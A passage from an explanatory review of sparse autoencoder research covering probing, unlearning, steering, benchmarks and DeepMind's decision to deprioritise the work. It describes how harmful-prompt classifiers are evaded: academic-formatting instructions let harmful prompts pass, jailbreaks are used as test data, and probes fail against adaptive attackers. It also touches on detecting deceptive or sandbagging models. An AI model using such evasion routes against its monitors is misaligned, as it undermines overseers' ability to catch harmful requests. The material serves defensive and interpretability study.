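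The failures on unfamiliar data were easier to explain. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. They also asked a language model to rank each probe's latents by relevance and dropped the ones that looked irrelevant. This helped on two of the three tasks they tried, but by much less than the SAE probes had lost.

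Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka SAE, newer designs tended to do slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on Llama 3.1 8B. They called the study a single datapoint and did not consider it a wholesale critique of SAEs. Probing is only one use of SAEs, and defenders later questioned whether it was a fair way to test them.

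### Why Anthropic's probes did better

Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. On prompts written by a language model, classifiers that used SAE latents matched or slightly outperformed those that used raw activations. On the one human-written dataset, the classifiers that used raw activations did slightly better.

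The latents had their largest advantage when the team translated prompts into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. On these prompts, the latent-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. Even so, Bricken and colleagues thought raw activations might be preferable when performance matters most, because SAEs add so much complexity. They also found that the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activations it failed to rebuild, worked about as well on its own as either the latents or the raw activations, so it too contained the information needed to spot a harmful prompt.

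Kantamneni and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. First, Anthropic tested only one task, which may have been among the few that suit SAEs. Second, the studies combined the tokens of a prompt differently. Most probes, including those in the main part of Kantamneni's study, read only the last token, while Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). Max-pooling works well for latents because a latent is usually inactive, so its maximum shows whether its concept came up at all.

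They had max-pooled the raw activations too, so the comparison looked even. But a single coordinate of a raw activation usually means nothing by itself. Taking the maximum of each one produces a list whose first number may come from the third token and its second from the fortieth, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes trained on such lists did poorly. They built a better baseline that learns which tokens to pay attention to. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the activation at token *t*, its score for the whole text is

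$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector *v* is an ordinary probe applied to every token. The vector *q* sets how much weight each token gets, and the weights add up to one. Both vectors are learned during training. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that this kind of pooling might help both types of classifier.

SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, on a random sample of 60 datasets, they beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added the attention-based baseline and let both the SAE probes and the baselines choose between pooling and the last token, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage came from letting only the SAE probes read the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues noted the same weakness in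 a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, in which pooled SAE probes beat single-token baselines on safety-related data.

The SAEs' training data may also have affected the results. Anthropic trained its SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the classifiers on every dataset except the human one. Kantamneni and Engels blamed their SAEs' trouble with translation on training text that was mostly English. DeepMind's SAEs did better on harmful requests after further training on real chats. An SAE made for one subject may therefore do much better than a general-purpose one, but training one for each subject loses some of the convenience of a single SAE that covers everything.

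### Finding mistakes in the data

Kantamneni and Engels had been most excited by the part of the first post about understanding datasets. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and it often looked right when it disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of English sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. For example, CoLA labels "Our love their" as grammatical.

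To check, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as correct. By this standard, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement when they asked people to re-judge their labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was right more often than a probe with 128 latents, which did better than logistic regression. Kantamneni and Engels took this as a real example of SAEs coping well with label noise. They reasoned that a classifier using a single latent could not fit the wrong labels.

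The paper took back part of this claim. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, and most of the sentences it classed as ungrammatical, contrary to their labels, were in fact ungrammatical. The single latent still scored best on the mislabelled sentences, but all the classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole set, roughly that of the original labels, which is 75% by definition. At 75% overall accuracy, a classifier that gets half of the mislabelled sentences right must get about 83% of the others right, while one that gets only 30% of the mislabelled sentences right must get 90% of the others right. The latent's advantage on mislabelled sentences was therefore offset by more errors on correctly labelled ones, so it was not a better judge of grammar.

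Another dataset mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT. The best latent had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. They could also find this with a baseline, because the logistic regression classifier responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text.

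In both cases, the researchers used an SAE to find the problem and only later showed that a baseline could have found it. This shows that SAEs aren't necessary, but not that someone using only the baseline would have noticed the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues thought SAEs still had a practical advantage because descriptions of many latents are already on Neuronpedia, a public website. They also pointed out that a baseline classifier gives only one direction to inspect, whereas an SAE probe can show several separate cues.

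Anthropic's study has the best example of such a cue. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They wrote three such instructions, with requests for things like an abstract and keywords, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Nearly all of the 900 new prompts passed as harmless, and they also fooled the classifier trained on raw activations. When the researchers used the raw activations to look for weak points, they found phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often. In this case the SAE led the researchers to a flaw that the simpler search missed, although that search was weak and looked at single coordinates.

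### Removing a cue that nobody labelled

SHIFT, which Casper had ranked among the better demonstrations on toy problems, is a method for removing a misleading cue once researchers have found it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on short biographies of professors and nurses. They trained a classifier to tell the professions apart using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. On a balanced test set, this classifier got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

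The usual remedy is to add examples that break the pattern, such as female professors. SHIFT is meant for cases where no such examples are available. The researchers estimated how much each latent affected the classifier's answers. A person then read the texts that activated the most influential latents and decided which latents were irrelevant to the job. The researchers switched off those 55 latents and could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data with them still off.

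*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later Alignment Forum post named after the dataset, describes a much simpler way to get the same result. Its approach was to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and train an ordinary probe on what was left:

| | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
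| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The groups in the last column are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the word-deletion probe used an earlier layer of the model than SHIFT's classifier did. At SHIFT's layer, word deletion reached only 86.5%. But an engineer can choose the layer, so SHIFT should be compared with word deletion's better result.

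*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* also examines which latents mattered most. Ten of the 55 came from the very start of the model, where an activation represents little more than the word itself. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, better than the 84% from switching off the other 45. On this dataset, SHIFT was largely a complicated way to ignore certain words. The post attributes this to the dataset being too easy and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

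One reply said the original experiment had shown that SHIFT works as intended, but the new result contradicted the claim that it beats other techniques on this task. The commenter thought SHIFT might still work on harder problems where deleting words would fail, but was unsure, because if SHIFT had succeeded only by imitating word deletion, both could fail. The 84% from the later latents is weak evidence that SHIFT can do more than imitate word deletion. SHIFT can also reveal a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas someone deleting words has to know which ones to delete. As of the post, nobody had used SHIFT to separate the concepts that matter most for safety, such as giving a correct answer and giving an answer the user will like.

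### Making a model forget

Companies may want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before they release it. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this with SAEs on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons. A model can guess the right answer by luck, so they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For one of the models, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

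They looked for latents that fired often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia. Whenever one fired, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number. Setting the value to zero didn't work. For example, one latent that responded to text about natural selection fired on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability. At about −20, it gave a wrong answer with equally high probability, and its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed. This looks more like pushing the model towards a different answer than removing its knowledge.

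With 10 to 20 latents, the method removed a large share of the correct answers. Farrell and colleagues compared it with RMU, a standard method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous topics. For similar amounts of unlearning, the SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but less to its predictions on ordinary web text. They concluded that SAEs, or the way they are used, would have to change a lot for the method to succeed.

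They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. They still used the SAE to detect when biology came up, but then pushed the activation in the direction of an unrelated latent. This worked much worse than using the right latent in one model, but just as well in the other. The second result suggests that the SAE was useful there only for detecting biology, which a linear probe could also do, and that any large disturbance to the activation would have had the same effect. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes a more favourable case for changing latents only when they fire.

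### A benchmark for comparing SAEs

It was hard to tell whether SAEs were getting better because results were scattered over so many tasks. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Some were familiar, such as loss recovered and the quality of descriptions. Others came from practical tasks, including Farrell's unlearning test and a version of SHIFT. One measure checks whether researchers can change a single fact about something in a model's output without changing the others, for instance by making the model output that Paris is in Japan but still output that people there speak French.

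Most new SAE designs had aimed at better reconstruction for a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that such gains did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, reconstructed activations slightly worse than its main rivals but led on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Larger SAEs reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe, but in most designs they were worse at isolating a concept in a small group of latents. Only the Matryoshka SAE generally got better at this as it grew. No single L0 was best for every task.

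SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other, so an SAE can rank first and still do worse than a method that doesn't use one. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and kept those tasks to make the benchmark broader. They found that a probe on a few SAE latents beat a probe on the same number of raw coordinates, but that baseline is easy to beat. Some measures were also noisy, and the unlearning test had only one usable set of questions because the model scored too low on the others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined the tests themselves.

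### Steering

The Golden Gate Bridge version of Claude made steering the best-known use of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with about a dozen other methods on 500 concepts. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, most of them written by a language model.

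To test steering, the researchers gave Gemma 2 ordinary instructions while pushing its activations towards a concept. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

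Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A model that talks about nothing but bridges therefore gets no credit if it ignores what the user asked. The researchers chose the strength of the push for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. They also tested how well the methods could detect the concepts in text. These are the averages for some of the methods:

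| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

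Telling the model to mention the concept worked best by far. The difference in means, a common way to compute a steering vector, beat the SAE at both tasks. Its lead in steering was modest. It did better than the SAE in 58.7% of direct comparisons, counting ties as half.

Detection improved a great deal when the researchers ignored the descriptions and used the 144 examples to find the best latent. The SAE had suitable latents for many of the concepts, but selecting them by description had picked the wrong ones. Even with the better latents, the SAE barely beat a classifier that only counted words. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe also had nearly the best score for detection and one of the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily work well for steering.

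Wu and colleagues partly blamed the SAE's poor performance on the descriptions, which often named particular words and missed more abstract ideas. They wondered whether better descriptions would help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and seldom in others, and used the tag as the label. After discarding rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent more carefully.

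On several forums, SAE steering had come close to LoRA's AxBench score. Prompting still scored higher, but the SAE nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept. The main remaining difference was that steering made the responses worse in other ways. Jørgensen and Hansen called steering "*controlled* damage". This makes steering less useful in a product, but researchers can still use it to confirm that a label is right.

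Jørgensen and Hansen called this a partial rebuttal, and that seems right. Their result shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested. It doesn't show that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept somebody needs, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents and kept the best matches. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because they used LoRA's old score. Prompting did better on the new labels than on AxBench's, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too.

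### Are the latents people understand the useful ones?

The case for steering with SAEs assumes that latents people can understand are also useful for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs on three models. They scored each SAE on interpretability, using SAEBench's test of latent descriptions, and on steering, using a measure based on AxBench.

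They then compared every pair of SAEs to check whether the one with the better descriptions also steered better. They summarised the result with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs in which the two scores agree minus the share in which they disagree, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The coefficient was 0.298, meaning the two scores agreed for about 65% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was clearest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active latents per token.

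Wang and colleagues suspected that most latents are not useful for steering. They proposed choosing latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, regardless of what the latent means. This raised steering scores by 52.52% on average compared with the best earlier selection rule. Among the latents chosen this way, interpretability no longer correlated with steering performance, and in some cases the correlation was negative. A company that only wants to change a model's behaviour may therefore do better to ignore the latents' descriptions, but it would lose the main reason for using an SAE instead of another source of directions.

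Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more encouraging on this point. When they stopped checking a latent's effect on the output and matched latents to tags by firing patterns alone, steering got only slightly worse. They also found little difference between very sparse SAEs and less sparse ones. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared whole SAEs by how predictable their latents were, and a latent that fires on a single common word is very predictable but is little use for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for latents that tracked a topic people had chosen to write about. They needed thousands of labelled posts to find these latents, and with that many labels a researcher could also train a probe or compute a difference in means.

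## Why did Google DeepMind's team deprioritise the research?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a great deal of work into SAEs. In the first of its *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* on the Alignment Forum, the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. About a year later, on 26 March 2025, the team published the second update, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in it that SAEs had performed worse than simple probes on a task chosen to suit SAEs, and that the team was turning to other research. The update was a set of short reports that the team thought worth sharing but not suited to a paper. Lewis Smith, one of the two lead authors, had published his doubts about the strong feature hypothesis seven months earlier.

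### Why test SAEs on a practical task?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs clearly found far more structure than chance would produce. But anyone who typed a sentence into Neuronpedia would see latents activate that didn't quite fit a clear explanation, and it was hard to say how much this mattered.

How much an SAE's flaws matter depends on what it is for. Some researchers hoped that latents would be the concepts a model really uses. The team thought current SAEs were far from this and wasn't sure that such a set of concepts exists. A decent approximation of what the model computes could be enough for other goals, such as debugging a strange failure or finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned.

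The team wanted to find out whether SAEs were becoming decent approximations. They reasoned that a tool that would later be good enough for those goals should make something new possible now, so they decided to compare SAEs with well-made baselines on a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They would count it as a good sign if the SAE won, or if it came close while working in a clearly different way. If the SAE failed, they would still have a test for future SAEs, as happened when Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment became part of SAEBench.

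Casper had asked for much the same thing in 2023, but this time the request came from people who had trained hundreds of SAEs. The argument is weakest as a prediction from present results, because some tools are of little use until they are nearly finished. A list of 60% of a model's features offers little assurance about the other 40%, so it would be unsurprising if SAEs failed a practical test at that stage. The argument is stronger against the hope that SAEs were already becoming practical tools and only needed some refinement.

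### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

The team wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. It chose to train probes on one kind of data and test them on another, that is, out of distribution (OOD).

Smith and colleagues describe three things a probe can learn from its training examples. Noise is a pattern in those examples that doesn't hold for new ones, even from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout the source but not elsewhere, as when all the harmful prompts in a collection happen to end with a bracket. The true signal holds everywhere. Enough data will get rid of noise, so a probe's performance on data from other sources depends mainly on whether it has learned the true signal or the spurious correlations.

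A dense probe computes a weighted sum of every number in the activation *x*. A sparse SAE probe uses only a small set *S* of latents:

$$\text{dense: } w \cdot x + b \qquad\qquad \text{sparse: } \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x) + b, \quad |S| = k$$

A dense probe can pick up many faint cues at once, such as a prompt's length, punctuation and tone, which a probe limited to five latents cannot do. The team expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. A sparse probe would then use only those latents, so it should do better than a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts.

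### Detecting harmful intent

The probes had to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The label depended on what the user wanted, not on how the model responded. A harmful request was still labelled harmful even if it included a successful jailbreak, which is wording that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. It also turned some harmful text into harmless requests, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in it. A probe that just looked for dangerous words would get these wrong. The test data used different sources, different jailbreaks and different harmless requests:

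| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless prompts | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Prompts that only sound toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, mostly based on role-play | Two unfamiliar ones |
| Harmless uses of harmful text | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
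| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

When jailbreaks of the same general type differed in strength, the team trained the probes on the weaker ones and tested them on the stronger ones.

The team ran its probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which gave the most reliable results. It tried max-pooling, as Anthropic had done for biological weapons, and also tried using only the token that marks the end of the user's message. Max-pooling was slightly better. The team suspected that max-pooling helped less than in Anthropic's study because the model had already gathered the information about harm at that final token.

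The researchers chose latents for the sparse probes in one of two ways. They either took the latents whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, or trained a probe with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero and kept the latents whose weights stayed nonzero. Both methods gave similar results.

### The opposite of the prediction

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data, and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. Smith and colleagues hadn't expected a simple linear classifier to do so well on a task that seemed complex.

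No single latent could fit the training data. With five or more latents, the probes closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and with about 20 they could fit the training data. They were also nearly perfect on validation data from the same sources. The team had predicted that these probes would generalise better than the dense probe to the unfamiliar prompts, but they got worse, while the dense probe hardly changed.

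The remaining gap in AUC was usually small, but small differences near the top can matter. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 puts one in every 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, while a probe with an AUC of 0.98 gets 20 wrong.

The experiment also couldn't have confirmed the prediction, because the dense probe scored 0.999 and no SAE probe could beat that by a meaningful amount. A harder test, on which dense probes made many mistakes, would have given SAE probes a chance to confirm it. The result still counts against SAEs because their probes did worse than the dense probe.

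The team ran another experiment that helps to show where the SAEs went wrong. It trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. These probes could use everything in the reconstruction, so any loss in performance had to come from the SAE and not from a limit on the number of latents. This is how much they lost compared with a probe on the original activations:

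| | Training data | Familiar test data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUC, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction would rank about 49 in every 1,000 pairs of unfamiliar prompts in the wrong order, compared with one for the ordinary dense probe. The SAE had therefore discarded something that helps a probe generalise. The loss barely showed on validation data, so anyone who had tested only on that data would have thought the reconstruction was good enough.

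### Could better training data close the gap?

After disappointing first results, the team fine-tuned its SAEs on real chats to make the comparison fairer. This closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe, even on unfamiliar prompts. Training new SAEs from scratch on chats helped about as much, but the team recommended fine-tuning because it was easier.

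Two further changes had no statistically significant effect. The researchers reset some of the latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing values were hard to adapt to chat data. They also added the prompts from the probing experiment to the SAE's training data, in case it had contained too few prompts of this kind. Smith and colleagues found this result curious and thought their set-up might be too noisy to detect small improvements.

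### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues offered several reasons why their prediction might have failed, and each has different consequences for SAEs:

| Possible explanation | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE would do badly with few latents |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts imprecisely | Better SAEs might succeed |
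| The SAE has no latents for some of the relevant concepts | More complete SAEs might succeed |
| The SAE represents misleading cues as well as it represents the real signal | SAE probes might succeed if someone removed the latents for those cues |

If harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts, SAEs might never isolate it or similar things people want to detect, which could be a fundamental problem. Harmful intent could instead be a vague idea that depends on the labeller's values, although the team pointed out that it would then be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well. But a dense probe can succeed by adding up hundreds of small contributions, even if the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Olah's example of a dog-head detector built from snouts, fur and eyes works the same way.

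The experiment on reconstructions suggests that imprecise or missing concepts explain at least part of the sparse probes' failure, because the SAE lost useful information before anyone chose any latents. It doesn't show which of the two was responsible, or how much of the failure they explain.

The original prediction didn't account for misleading cues. Limiting a probe to five latents limits how many cues it can use, but doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. If every harmful prompt in the training data ends with a bracket, a latent for closing brackets would work very well on that data. Someone would have to look at the latents and reject that one. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model do this, their SAE probes regained only a little of the performance they had lost on unfamiliar data.

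Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, got better results from a similar idea without using an SAE. They took the 100 directions along which a Llama model's activations varied most in a set of role-played deceptions, then used a language model to judge from examples whether each direction would still indicate deception in other settings. A probe limited to the 19 most promising directions had an AUC of 0.881 on a test about concealing insider trading, compared with 0.706 for an ordinary probe. On a test about deliberately underperforming, the AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. This supports the idea that choosing directions by their meaning can help a probe generalise, at least for one model and one source of training data.

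However, removing bad latents may not be enough. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from many datasets and found that 14 of the 50 most influential SAE latents owed much of their influence to the inclusion of one dataset. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents carried the same misleading information.

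All four explanations predict that the SAE would perform well on familiar data and worse elsewhere, as the team saw, so the result can't show which is right. Researchers could distinguish between them using artificial data, where they would know which concepts determine the label and could check whether the SAE had learned them. The team guessed that several explanations were true at once, and admitted that this made it hard to draw a clear conclusion, but still thought the result was a bad sign for the usefulness of SAEs. The cause matters much more to someone deciding whether to keep improving SAEs than to an engineer who needs a detector today, because two of the four explanations suggest that improvement would help.

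### The SAEs had helped their competitor

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was slightly biased against SAEs. They had used SAE latents to find differences in form between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as questions appearing only in the harmless set. They then cleaned up the data for both kinds of probe. Without this, the dense probe would presumably have learned to rely on those differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

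The central prediction was that SAE probes would be better at ignoring misleading cues, but the team had removed the most obvious cues before the final comparison. The experiment compares SAE probes with ordinary probes on data that had already been cleaned using an SAE. An engineer without an SAE might have started with worse data and ended up with a worse probe. But the sparse probes might have picked up the same cues, since the SAE had latents for them. The team thought it could probably have found the problems by other means, given more time, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar ones using an ordinary probe.

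### Were the dense probes as good as they looked?

In its summary, the team said linear probes work well and need few resources, and suggested using them to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. Later studies suggest a score of 0.999 was unusual.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also tested probes on HarmBench and AdvBench after training them on other harmful prompts. All the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar data, but each recognised at most 31% of the HarmBench prompts, and one recognised none. The researchers also rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed most of these as harmful.

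Two differences may explain much of the contrast with DeepMind's result. DeepMind's training data included harmful text in harmless requests, which teaches a probe not to rely on wording alone. The studies also used different measures. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for flagging one. If a probe scores every harmless prompt in a new dataset 0.1 and every harmful one 0.3, its AUC is perfect, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags none of the harmful prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) confirms that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another. Its probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

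Fomin's study is closer to a repeat of DeepMind's comparison. Fomin trained probes on all the datasets but one and tested them on that one, leaving out each in turn. On Llama 3.1 8B, a dense probe had an AUC of 0.912 and a probe on SAE latents had 0.838. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe did better, with 76.2% accuracy to the dense probe's 68.3%. Fomin's SAE probes could use all the latents, so the study doesn't test whether using only a few helps. It shows that the dense probe's advantage depends on the model, the SAE or both.

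Several members of the DeepMind team went on to develop probes for Gemini, Google's main AI model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks are now in use. Their best probes were about as accurate as asking a Gemini model to judge each prompt, and used a tiny fraction of the compute. But probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones until the researchers changed the design, and even the new designs did little against attackers who adapt to them. The researchers built on several earlier designs, including the attention-based probe that Kantamneni and colleagues had made as a baseline for testing SAEs. The team was right that probes need little enough compute to use in practice, but developing them took much more work than the March 2025 result suggested.

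### How much of the decision rested on this test?

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but said that these alone would not have made them change direction. They also cited negative results on probing, unlearning and steering from Kantamneni, Farrell, Wu and their colleagues, and work at Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. They thought the few clear wins over baselines involved rather contrived tasks, such as controlling whether a model writes regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), which an SAE can probably isolate easily.

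Nanda gave a similar account in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments. Nanda had been influenced by several failures on practical tasks, how narrow the successes were, and the faults researchers kept finding in SAEs, such as absorption and missing features. The team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent experiment. Nanda would have been happy if SAEs had been only slightly worse than probes, but thought the size of the gap meant SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

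The team's main argument was that no single failure says much, because nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs, but if they were a big step forward, good uses should not be so hard to find. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a transformative SAE would beat the baselines on half of all sensible tasks, a merely decent one would do so on a tenth, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. The probability that the SAE is transformative after *n* failures in a row is

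$$P = \frac{0.5^n}{0.5^n + 0.9^n}$$

As an invented example, a team might start out 50% confident in a research programme. One failure might lower its confidence to 36%, which is no reason to abandon the programme, but four similar failures would lower it to about 9%. The team could therefore find each result inconclusive and still change its mind.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but these were only partly independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote Kantamneni's study, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both Farrell's study and the DeepMind post. The studies of probing, unlearning and steering also relied heavily on Gemma models, so a problem with the SAEs available for those models could have affected all of them. If so, the formula should count the four failures as fewer than four. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on a Llama model, however, which makes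 a problem specific to Gemma less likely.

### What the team did and did not decide

The team put aside fundamental SAE research, its term for work on understanding and improving SAEs, at least for the time being. It no longer believed that a little more work would make models easy to understand. It also thought related methods such as transcoders and crosscoders were unlikely to be a "gamechanger" soon and might never be.

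The team also speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. It thought the large investment had made most sense when SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability research. If they were only one useful tool among several, they deserved a smaller share of researchers' time. That argument is compatible with some people continuing to work on SAEs.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider SAEs useless and were not committing to giving up on them. They planned to keep using them, and were especially hopeful about investigating strange behaviour in models, where an SAE might suggest an explanation that nobody had thought of. They were reluctant to predict what future SAEs would be like because they thought it very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix.

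The team advised people who continued working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. They preferred that researchers find the cause of a known fault, try a remedy and check that the fault has become less common. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, or for other methods of grouping activations that would do a similar job. Someone who only wants a useful tool may accept a slightly worse SAE if it takes far less compute.

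The team said it might return to the research if a direction seemed especially important and feasible, or if there was significant progress on the core problems. It didn't say how much progress would be enough. In the meantime, it planned to study how models change during training, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. By the end of the year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had adopted practical tests to guide its interpretability research in general.

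The team also kept producing SAEs. On 19 December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team trained more than a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data, and it believed the release was the largest of open interpretability tools by any AI lab. The new SAEs used the Matryoshka method and a penalty on latents that fire too often, and those for the chat models were fine-tuned from those for the base models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues repeated that fundamental research on SAEs was no longer a priority, and said they hoped other researchers would find the tools useful.

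## How did defenders answer the negative results?

Sam Marks, who had co-written SHIFT and the study of hidden objectives, wrote the longest reply to DeepMind's March 2025 post. He argued on X with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, two of the post's co-authors, and then copied the exchange into the post's comments. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, another co-author, joined in there.

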